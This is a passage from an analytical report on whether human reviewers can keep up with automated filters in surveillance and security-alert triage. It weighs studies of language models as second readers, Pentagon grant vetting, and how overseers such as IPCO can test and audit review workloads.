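Later methods are designed to learn while the team is working. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for people who come and go with their shifts and become less accurate when tired. The method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) also learns what each reviewer is good at, and uses a queue to keep workloads within long-run limits. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for referring a case to a person varies with how busy the experts are, and the system learns from human decisions that arrive late and only for the cases it referred.

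These methods tend to favour a few experts, which *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) tries to correct. Training can also be expensive if every expert has to judge every example, so *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes asking only some of them. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2025 system that referred 37% fewer security alerts to people, but place it in their weakest class of evidence because the analysts' feedback was simulated.

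### An AI second reader

A language model could read all 10,090 flagged messages before any person does and dismiss those it classifies as innocent. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones. That leaves 1,086 messages, of which 1,000 are false flags and about 86 are correct. The team can read 1,440, so it could read them all and keep about a quarter of its time for busy days. It would see nine more correctly flagged messages than it would by raising the threshold.

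The result is much worse if the language model makes the same mistakes as the first filter. If it dismisses only 60% of the false flags, 4,000 remain, and the team has 4,086 messages to read, almost three times its capacity of 1,440. The agency could raise the first filter's threshold until 1,440 messages were left. In the two-curve model, the reviewers would then see about 79 messages of interest, only two more than without the language model.

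Wrong dismissals matter just as much. If the language model, as second reader, dismisses more than about 14% of the correct flags, fewer than 77 of them reach the team, and the agency would do better to raise the threshold and not use the model.

### Laboratory tests of AI triage

Several tests from 2026 measured how often language models wrongly dismiss attack alerts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of network records containing a multi-stage attack. They gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, to GPT-4.1 and let it search the records for more evidence. They tried five common ways of organising its work, such as taking a majority vote or having the model check its own answer. The best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

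The model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. With one approach, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Having the model check its own answers made the results worse. In one version, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

The five approaches also tended to miss the same attack alerts. If their mistakes had been independent, at most about 17 would have escaped all five, but 26 did. At least one approach flagged each of the other 199, so an agency could refer an alert to a person whenever any of the five flagged it. In this test, that rule would have referred 88% of attack alerts and 14% of harmless ones.

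Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one copy of the model proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can dismiss an alert only if it has found positive signs that the activity is harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough investigation. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. But the attack alerts in this sample were unusually easy to tell from the harmless ones. Two rules about faulty web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so software that flagged only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The test is therefore better evidence of how models reason than of how well they would separate real threats from convincing lookalikes.

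Canale tested newer models as second readers in the simulated company, and they removed about 90% of the false alarms. However, Gemini 4 also closed every alert about 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and a cheaper Gemini model did so for 17. With so few attacks, the true share that Gemini 4 would lose this way could plausibly be from 17% to 48%. Attacks that appear in a single message might be lost more often, because there may be only one alert to close.

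Other tests have been more encouraging. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent kept 97.1% of 475 true alerts and rejected 73.4% of 319 false ones. Human analysts are said to keep 85–90% of true alerts under time pressure, but that range comes from general operational figures, not from people judging the same cases. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 classified 97.1% of alerts correctly in one dataset. However, the dataset had only five true alerts, and GPT-5 recognised four of them, which is compatible with a detection rate as low as 28%.

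The table applies some of these rates to the hypothetical agency. Computer alerts differ from messages, so the table only illustrates how much the results depend on the two rates.

| Second reader | False flags dismissed | Correct flags dismissed | Messages left to read | Of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a higher threshold | – | – | 1,440 | 77 |
| Canale, Gemini 4 | 90% | 31% | 1,062 | 62 |
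| Canale, cheaper Gemini model | 92% | 44% | 850 | 50 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, best existing approach | 99.9% | 40.4% | 64 | 54 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, new design | 98.8% | 3.1% | 207 | 87 |
| *SIR-Bench* | 73.4% | 2.9% | 2,747 | 87 |

Three of the five second readers would leave the team with fewer messages of interest than a higher threshold would. The *SIR-Bench* agent would leave more messages than the team could read, but if the agency also raised the first threshold to bring the number within the team's capacity, the team would still see about 84 messages of interest.

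An agency can limit the damage by deciding in advance which alerts the model may dismiss. In Canale's full system, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it reported high confidence. Of the 127 attacks the system detected in three simulations, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. It dismissed four attacks in three further simulations. The system also detected only 17% of attacks of types that its rules had not been tuned for, and reviewing its alerts a second time could not recover the attacks it missed.

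Training can also push a model towards closing alerts. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alarm, half a point for referring an attack and nothing for referring a false alarm, and deducted a point for closing an attack. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and referring it scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. At the hypothetical agency, where missed attacks are very expensive, a person should read any alert with p above 0.05%. After this training, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks, up from 36%. Canale considers the reward a likely cause but could not test this directly.

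### AI triage at work

Field results give more evidence on time saved than on attacks missed. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They built an AI assistant that looked up the evidence for an alert and drafted a report but left the decision to the analyst. In the last four months, other analysts could choose to use it. These analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the closing reports studied, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time on each alert.

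The comparison relies on analysts' reports of how long the work used to take, and those who chose to use the assistant most may have been those it suited best. Analysts' reuse of drafts also doesn't show that the drafts were right, since automation bias would also lead them to reuse drafts. Banstola and colleagues attribute much of the uptake to how easily people could check the output. The assistant presented evidence in the form analysts already used, and a later version added screenshots of the pages it had consulted.

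If such an assistant cut the hypothetical team's average review from five minutes to three, the 20 reviewers could read 2,400 messages a day instead of 1,440. With the threshold lowered to match, they would see about 81 messages of interest instead of 77, a small gain, as with a larger team.

Older kinds of machine learning are also in use. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions, then closes harmless alerts and passes on critical ones. It reportedly misses few attacks. However, a system that imitates analysts can also learn their mistakes. If analysts habitually dismissed a kind of attack and nobody discovered the error, the system would be scored as correct for dismissing it too.

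Vendors' claims are harder to assess. Prophet Security reports that 72% of teams already using AI had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, and that 46% of teams that built their own tools had scrapped or replaced them. Both findings favour Prophet, which sells a ready-made product, though they may still be true. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on 444 responses, found that 79% of centres use AI or machine learning but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. Teams that use AI have therefore not necessarily worked out what it may decide.

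### Vetting academics funded by the Pentagon

The American military has turned to automation after a watchdog criticised its staffing. The Pentagon funds academic research that researchers can publish openly, and it is supposed to check recipients for undisclosed ties to foreign adversaries, chiefly China. In May 2025 the inspector general reported that two overseers were too few for more than 27,000 awards and that the Pentagon had not asked for more staff, according to Navy Times. When the newspaper's reporter asked about hiring, an official pointed to a January 2026 directive that requires the department's AI office to identify tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring, and to create a common database of research grants.

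Two people with 1,320 productive hours a year each could spend just under six minutes on every award. About 20 people could spend an hour on each, although awards that name several researchers would take longer. Hiring was therefore a realistic alternative for a department of that size, at least for a basic check.

The inspector general found that about 80% of the sampled Air Force funding transactions lacked documents that can reveal conflicts of interest. Software can list the missing documents, but it cannot check disclosures that nobody collected against a list of banned organisations.

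A language model can also misread the documents it has. A congressional committee used AI tools for part of a September 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. According to Navy Times, the report named a Chinese laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which involved no American authors or federal money. The report also treated a paper that only cited military-funded work as a project the military had funded. The committee declined to comment.

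Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said people had made the same mistakes in the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. Investigators had treated a shared publication as proof of direct contact. Software that learns from publication records could make the same error, and a human reviewer who shares the assumption would not notice it.

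Supporters and critics of the plan both want people to make the final judgement. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for security clearances, said the scale of research collaboration requires automation, which helps analysts concentrate on what matters. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would use AI for simple, laborious tasks such as matching names against blacklists, but said people who know Chinese language and culture still have to inspect its work. The Pentagon says the tools will add to human expertise but does not disclose its criteria.

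Whether two overseers would be enough depends on the tools' error rate, which Navy Times does not give. If the tools wrongly flagged 5% of awards, they would produce about 1,350 false flags a year, and the overseers could spend just under two hours on each. Continuous monitoring would add more false flags, because it screens the same people again whenever their records change.

### Is reading a summary an inspection?

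A reviewer who reads only an AI summary sees less private material and can review more cases. People who count this as inspection can point out that officials have always worked from summaries. GCHQ's analysts read an index before deciding which items to open, and a minister reads a briefing before signing a warrant. The reviewer still makes the decision and can ask for the original if something seems wrong.

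The opposing view is that such a reviewer has inspected the summary but not the message. If the model left out the sentence that shows a threat was a joke, the reviewer has no reason to look for it. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) warns that confident, well-formatted output may go unchallenged.

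Such omissions could easily cancel the benefit of a second reader. In the favourable example, 86 messages of interest reach the team. If one summary in ten leaves out the decisive detail, even perfect reviewers would recognise only about 77 of them. They would see about as many by raising the threshold and reading the messages in full.

The number of cases a team can handle depends on whether reviewers can check the summary against its source, and how often they do. Suppose that reading a summary takes one minute and opening the original takes five more. A team of 20 could handle 7,200 cases a day if it never opened an original, so an agency that plans for that number is in effect planning for no checks. If the reviewers opened one original in five, they could handle 3,600.

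Accepting a summary is easiest to justify when the reviewer is only deciding what to read next. It is hard to justify when the agency may stop or search someone as a result, because the reviewer's only grounds for suspicion then come from the machine. Relying entirely on a summary would probably also breach the EU's rule that people review passenger matches by non-automated means.

### Does cheaper reading lead to more screening?

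Agencies have good reasons to use any time they save to look at more people. GCHQ's analytical capability was one of the resources that limited how many internet links it tapped, so better analysis would have removed one reason for restraint. British police chiefs restored a lower face-search threshold because forces wanted more leads rather than less work. The Pentagon's directive calls for continuous monitoring as well as clearing the checks that staff had no time for.

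Organisations won't necessarily screen more when review takes less staff time. A security centre that ignores 28% of its alerts can investigate those first, without collecting new data. An agency could also give its analysts more time for each result, or employ fewer analysts. Warrants and budgets may prevent it from screening more even if its staff have time. None of the studies of AI triage described here measured whether organisations widened their screening after review began to take less time, so the argument that they would rests on incentives and a few examples.

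If the hypothetical agency expanded, much of the gain in privacy would disappear. With the better second reader, its team could review 354 more messages a day, so the agency could screen 13.3 million messages instead of 10 million. Reviewers would then open about 1,330 innocent messages a day, almost as many as the 1,363 they opened before the agency bought the language model. The model would also read about 12,000 others that no person saw.

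## How can an overseer judge in advance whether the planned inspection is feasible?

A judge, minister or inspector who has to approve a filter can test the inspection plan before the agency switches the filter on, and can repeat the test later as an audit. The overseer needs five figures from the agency and two rules. The table shows answers the hypothetical agency might give for its original plan.

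| What to ask for | The agency's answer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Volume screened | 10 million messages a day | Whether the agency expects it to grow |
| Flagged results | 4,900 to 18,500 a day, most likely 10,090 | How large the test was, and whether it resembled live traffic |
| Time per result | 4 to 8 minutes, most likely 5 | Whether the average includes paperwork and the hardest cases |
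| Staff | 20 reviewers on duty, each reading for six hours | What else they have to do |
| Maximum backlog | One day's work | How soon a flagged message becomes useless |
| Rule for overload | None | Whether the agency drops, stores or acts on unread results |
| Rule for changing the threshold | The team leader decides | Whom the leader has to tell |

Published checklists cover most of these points but give no figures. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel asks who may change a model's settings and when, and whether the agency can halt the work partway to avoid producing unnecessary results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that reviewers do no other tasks during reviews. At the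 hypothetical agency, the maximum might be 72 messages, a full day's reading for one person. That limit would protect the quality of the reading, but any further messages would stay in the queue, so the agency would still need a rule for overload.

The staffing figure can mislead if several filters send results to the same people. Two filters that each take up 80% of a team's time would both pass if checked separately, even though the team couldn't handle both. Janjeva and colleagues suggested that agencies monitor intrusion by counting their automated systems, comparing the number with previous years, and mapping how the systems feed into one another. An overseer could add the review teams to the same map.

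### Does the plan pass?

In the table below, the low estimate combines the fewest flags with the fastest reviews, and the high estimate combines the most flags with the slowest reviews. The queue grows every day if the load is above 100%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages 20 reviewers can read a day | 1,800 | 1,440 | 900 |
| Original plan: messages flagged a day | 4,900 | 10,090 | 18,500 |
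| Original plan: load | 272% | 701% | 2,056% |
| Revised plan: messages flagged a day | 960 | 1,150 | 1,380 |
| Revised plan: load | 53% | 80% | 153% |

The original plan fails at all three estimates, so the overseer can reject it without deciding which estimate is right. At the middle estimate, the backlog would exceed one day's work about four hours after the filter started.

In the revised plan, the agency keeps its 20 reviewers and raises the threshold until the filter flags about 1,150 messages a day. This leaves a fifth of the team's time free. In the two-curve model, the higher threshold also reduces the number of messages of interest that the filter flags from 90 to 75 out of 100.

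The agency's earlier test of 10,000 innocent messages is too small to support this plan. At the new threshold, a test of that size would produce about one mistake, which is compatible with anything from 25 to 5,600 false flags a day. The table is therefore based on a hypothetical test in which the agency checked a million innocent messages and found 108 mistakes.

The revised plan passes at the low and middle estimates but fails at the high one, mainly because review times are uncertain. The team can just keep up with 1,380 flags a day if a review takes five minutes, but even 1,150 are too many if it takes eight. The overseer should therefore ask for a timed trial before a larger test of the filter. If review times vary as much as in the earlier example, where one message in ten takes 32 minutes, a single day's 1,440 reviews would measure the average to within about half a minute. If that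 average were five minutes, the high estimate would be about five and a half, and the load at that estimate would fall from 153% to about 105%.

The overseer could also approve the plan on condition that the agency raises the threshold whenever the team falls behind. At the high estimate, cutting the queue to 80% of what the team can read would reduce the number of flagged messages of interest from 75 to about 70 a day. The overseer can decide beforehand whether that loss is acceptable. Without such a rule, tired reviewers will probably decide what to skip.

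Approval does little to limit the number of flags if the team leader can lower the threshold afterwards. Lowering it by a fifth of a standard deviation, or drift of the same size, would more than double the flags, to about 2,400 a day. The overseer could require the agency to return for another review if it flags more than 1,440 messages a day for a week. Some agencies already reconsider projects after approval. One law enforcement lawyer told Janjeva and colleagues that their organisation had stopped projects it no longer expected to achieve their aims.

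An overseer who applied the EDPS's standard might reject even the revised plan. The EDPS considers a system badly designed if it frequently needs human intervention to avoid harm, and holds that an organisation should not use such a system until it has fixed the problem. About 93% of the messages flagged under the revised plan are innocent, so reviewers would have to overrule the filter most of the time. The standard makes sense for software that decides cases, but it is too strict for software that only chooses what people read, provided that the agency never acts on a flagged message that nobody has read.

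### Testing the messages nobody reads

At the original threshold, about one in a million discarded messages is of interest, or 10 of the nearly 10 million discarded each day. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an auditor would have to read 3 million randomly chosen discards and find none of interest. At five minutes each, this would take 250,000 hours, or nearly six years of work for the 20 reviewers.

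Even a much better filter could fail this test. If it lost only one message of interest a day, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the sample contained one. A smaller, more practical sample would show almost nothing. If the auditor read 3,000 discards and found no messages of interest, they could conclude only that the filter loses fewer than about 10,000 a day, which is no help because only 100 exist.

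Random sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose the software cannot open one type of attachment and discards every message that has one. If these messages make up 1% of discards, a random sample of 300 discards has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

An overseer can also check reviewers' decisions by sampling. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of logged decisions, for example 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. A 10% sample would be a million messages a day for the filter, but only 115 for the reviewers in the revised plan. If the reviewers recognise 70% of the messages of interest they read, they wrongly dismiss about 22 a day, or 2% of their dismissals. A 10% sample would contain about two of these wrong dismissals every day.

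An auditor is more likely to find a lost message by sampling the discards that scored just below the original threshold. In the two-curve model, about half of the 10 lost messages are among the 20,000 highest-scoring discards. That is about one in 4,000, so a sample of 12,000 from this group would very probably include at least one. Reviewing the sample would still take the whole team eight days, and it would miss any message that scored very low because the filter had not been trained on that kind of plot.

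All these samples reduce privacy, and the agency has to keep discards it would otherwise delete. During the test, for example, the Metropolitan Police would have to stop destroying the templates of faces that don't match.

To measure rare misses, the auditor can plant test messages in the traffic before it reaches the filter. Suppose the auditor plants 100 messages of interest under the revised plan. The filter flags 75 and misses 25. The reviewers then approve 53 of the flagged messages and dismiss 22. The whole system therefore finds about 53% of such messages, with a 95% range of 43% to 63%. The additional reading takes about six hours. In this example, the plan passes the workload test at the middle estimate but still loses almost half of the messages of interest.

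The result applies only to the kinds of message the auditor thought to plant. If the planted messages resemble the examples the filter learned from, the filter will seem better than it is. Planting all 100 on one day would also raise the share of messages of interest in the queue from 6.5% to about 12%, and reviewers find more targets when targets are more common. Planting five a day for 20 days would distort the result much less.

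A convincing planted message can also set off a real operation, so somebody has to keep a secret list of these messages and withdraw each one before an officer acts on it. The EDPS recommends planted tests only when they can't harm anyone or impair reviewers' work, and wants organisations to record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

Either method could easily have failed to detect a recent problem at GCHQ, which involved false positives rather than false negatives. Martin reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says* (2026) that GCHQ had wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism. Its method for finding unknown suspects was unreliable because one internet application worked in an unusual way. Officers stopped people at ports or airports on five occasions, detained them, copied data from their devices and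 took their biometrics.

IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. Relatively few people used the application, so a random sample might have included none of them. An auditor who didn't know about the application's unusual behaviour would have had no reason to plant a test for it. Checking the results of stops might have exposed the pattern, but only after officers had detained someone.

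### The dispute over numbers

Janjeva and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether to use numbers when judging proportionality. One said that percentages or equations could make a case easier to explain to a Judicial Commissioner, but doubted that they could capture the differences between cases. Another thought an agency could score each technique for intrusiveness. The agency would have to adjust the scores when it combined techniques, because several together can intrude more than the sum of their effects.

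Interviewees with a legal background generally had the most objections. One law enforcement representative feared that a mathematical approach would give "false confidence", especially in middling cases where the details matter most. Others pointed out that an intrusion may be momentary or hard to predict, and that whether a measure is justified depends on the circumstances. One government lawyer rejected formulas and preferred to ask whether enough evidence supported the line of inquiry. Janjeva and colleagues thought this test might be too simple.

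Some academic critics argue that it makes no sense to compare a 30% infringement of a right with a 31% one. Deciding what counts as a drawback or a benefit requires a value judgement. The legal scholar Anne Peters, whom Janjeva and colleagues quote, says that checklists and rankings can't resolve conflicts between groups, and that an open society has to argue about the reasons.

Janjeva and colleagues took a position between the two sides, wanting assessments to be more consistent and systematic without unduly restricting professional judgement. They treated factors such as volume, time, accuracy and uncertainty as naturally numerical. For other factors, such as sensitivity, they thought it might only be possible to rank one dataset above another. They also held that nobody can set the greatest acceptable intrusion from the volume and sensitivity of the data alone, because it also depends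 on the urgency of the investigation and the consequences of missing something.

The objections apply much more strongly to a score for intrusion than to a count of messages. An overseer does not have to assign a value to privacy to see that a team that can read 1,440 messages a day cannot read 10,090. False confidence is still a danger, because drift can make even a narrow range wrong.

A feasible plan may still be disproportionate or unlawful. Janjeva and colleagues cite a 2023 ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal warned that describing a failure as a risk does not excuse an actual breach of the rules. Similarly, an agency would not solve an overload by recording "high risk of overload" in its application.

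### What overseers publish

The advisory panel's published work has moved from numerical measures towards guiding questions. The panel was involved in a conference on privacy metrics in 2018. According to IPCO's list of the panel's publications, a 2021 report introduced numerical approaches to proportionality and set out a research programme, and a paper and aide-memoire on the factors that affect intrusion followed in 2022. The AI aid, published in 2025, states that its questions have no correct or incorrect answers. The panel may have developed working metrics without publishing them, since IPCO says much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish.

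IPCO (2025) limits its interest in AI to how public authorities use it with investigatory powers, particularly where it affects privacy or widens surveillance. Its inspectors now use a framework to identify such cases, according to IPCO's annual report for 2024. The framework helps them decide what to examine, but they would still need workload figures to judge whether a review team can cope.

IPCO has its own capacity problem. In 2024 it authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections, while overseeing about 600 public authorities. Applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% since 2020, and authorities were marking more of them as urgent, which put pressure on IPCO's staff. Its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. IPCO warned that further cuts would probably force it to change its service. Like an overloaded review team,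 it might have to inspect less often or less thoroughly, or take longer to authorise requests for data.

IPCO published its newest annual report, covering 2025, on 29 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) gives two of its figures, 346,998 authorisations for communications data and four errors that IPCO classed as serious. That is about one serious error for every 87,000 authorisations. This ratio is not an error rate for human inspection, because an authorisation allows an authority to obtain data and doesn't show how many records anybody read. The error count also includes only errors that came to light and met the definition of serious.

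No intelligence oversight body appears to publish how many flagged results people inspect or how often those people are wrong. The German government publishes the closest figures, on passengers, but they don't show how many correct matches the reviewers dismissed. Oversight bodies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) discussed national approaches to AI at their 2025 meeting, according to a summary by their council, FIORC.

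The campaign group Privacy International complains in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret. Agencies can reasonably object that publishing how much they read would help targets estimate their chance of escaping notice. An overseer could reveal less by publishing only whether review teams kept up with their queues. Results from planted tests would be more useful to the public, but also to anyone trying to evade the filter.

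Secrecy from the public matters less if overseers can see everything, as British overseers usually can. But in 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to certain documents, the first such refusal by a public authority. The Commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

An agency may also lack the records an overseer needs. The 2025 report criticised GCHQ for taking too long to investigate the loss of portable storage devices, which GCHQ estimated "in the thousands", according to Martin. GCHQ said this was a record-keeping problem, which it had corrected. If an agency has never timed its reviews or counted its unread results, the overseer may have to make approval conditional on a trial that measures both.
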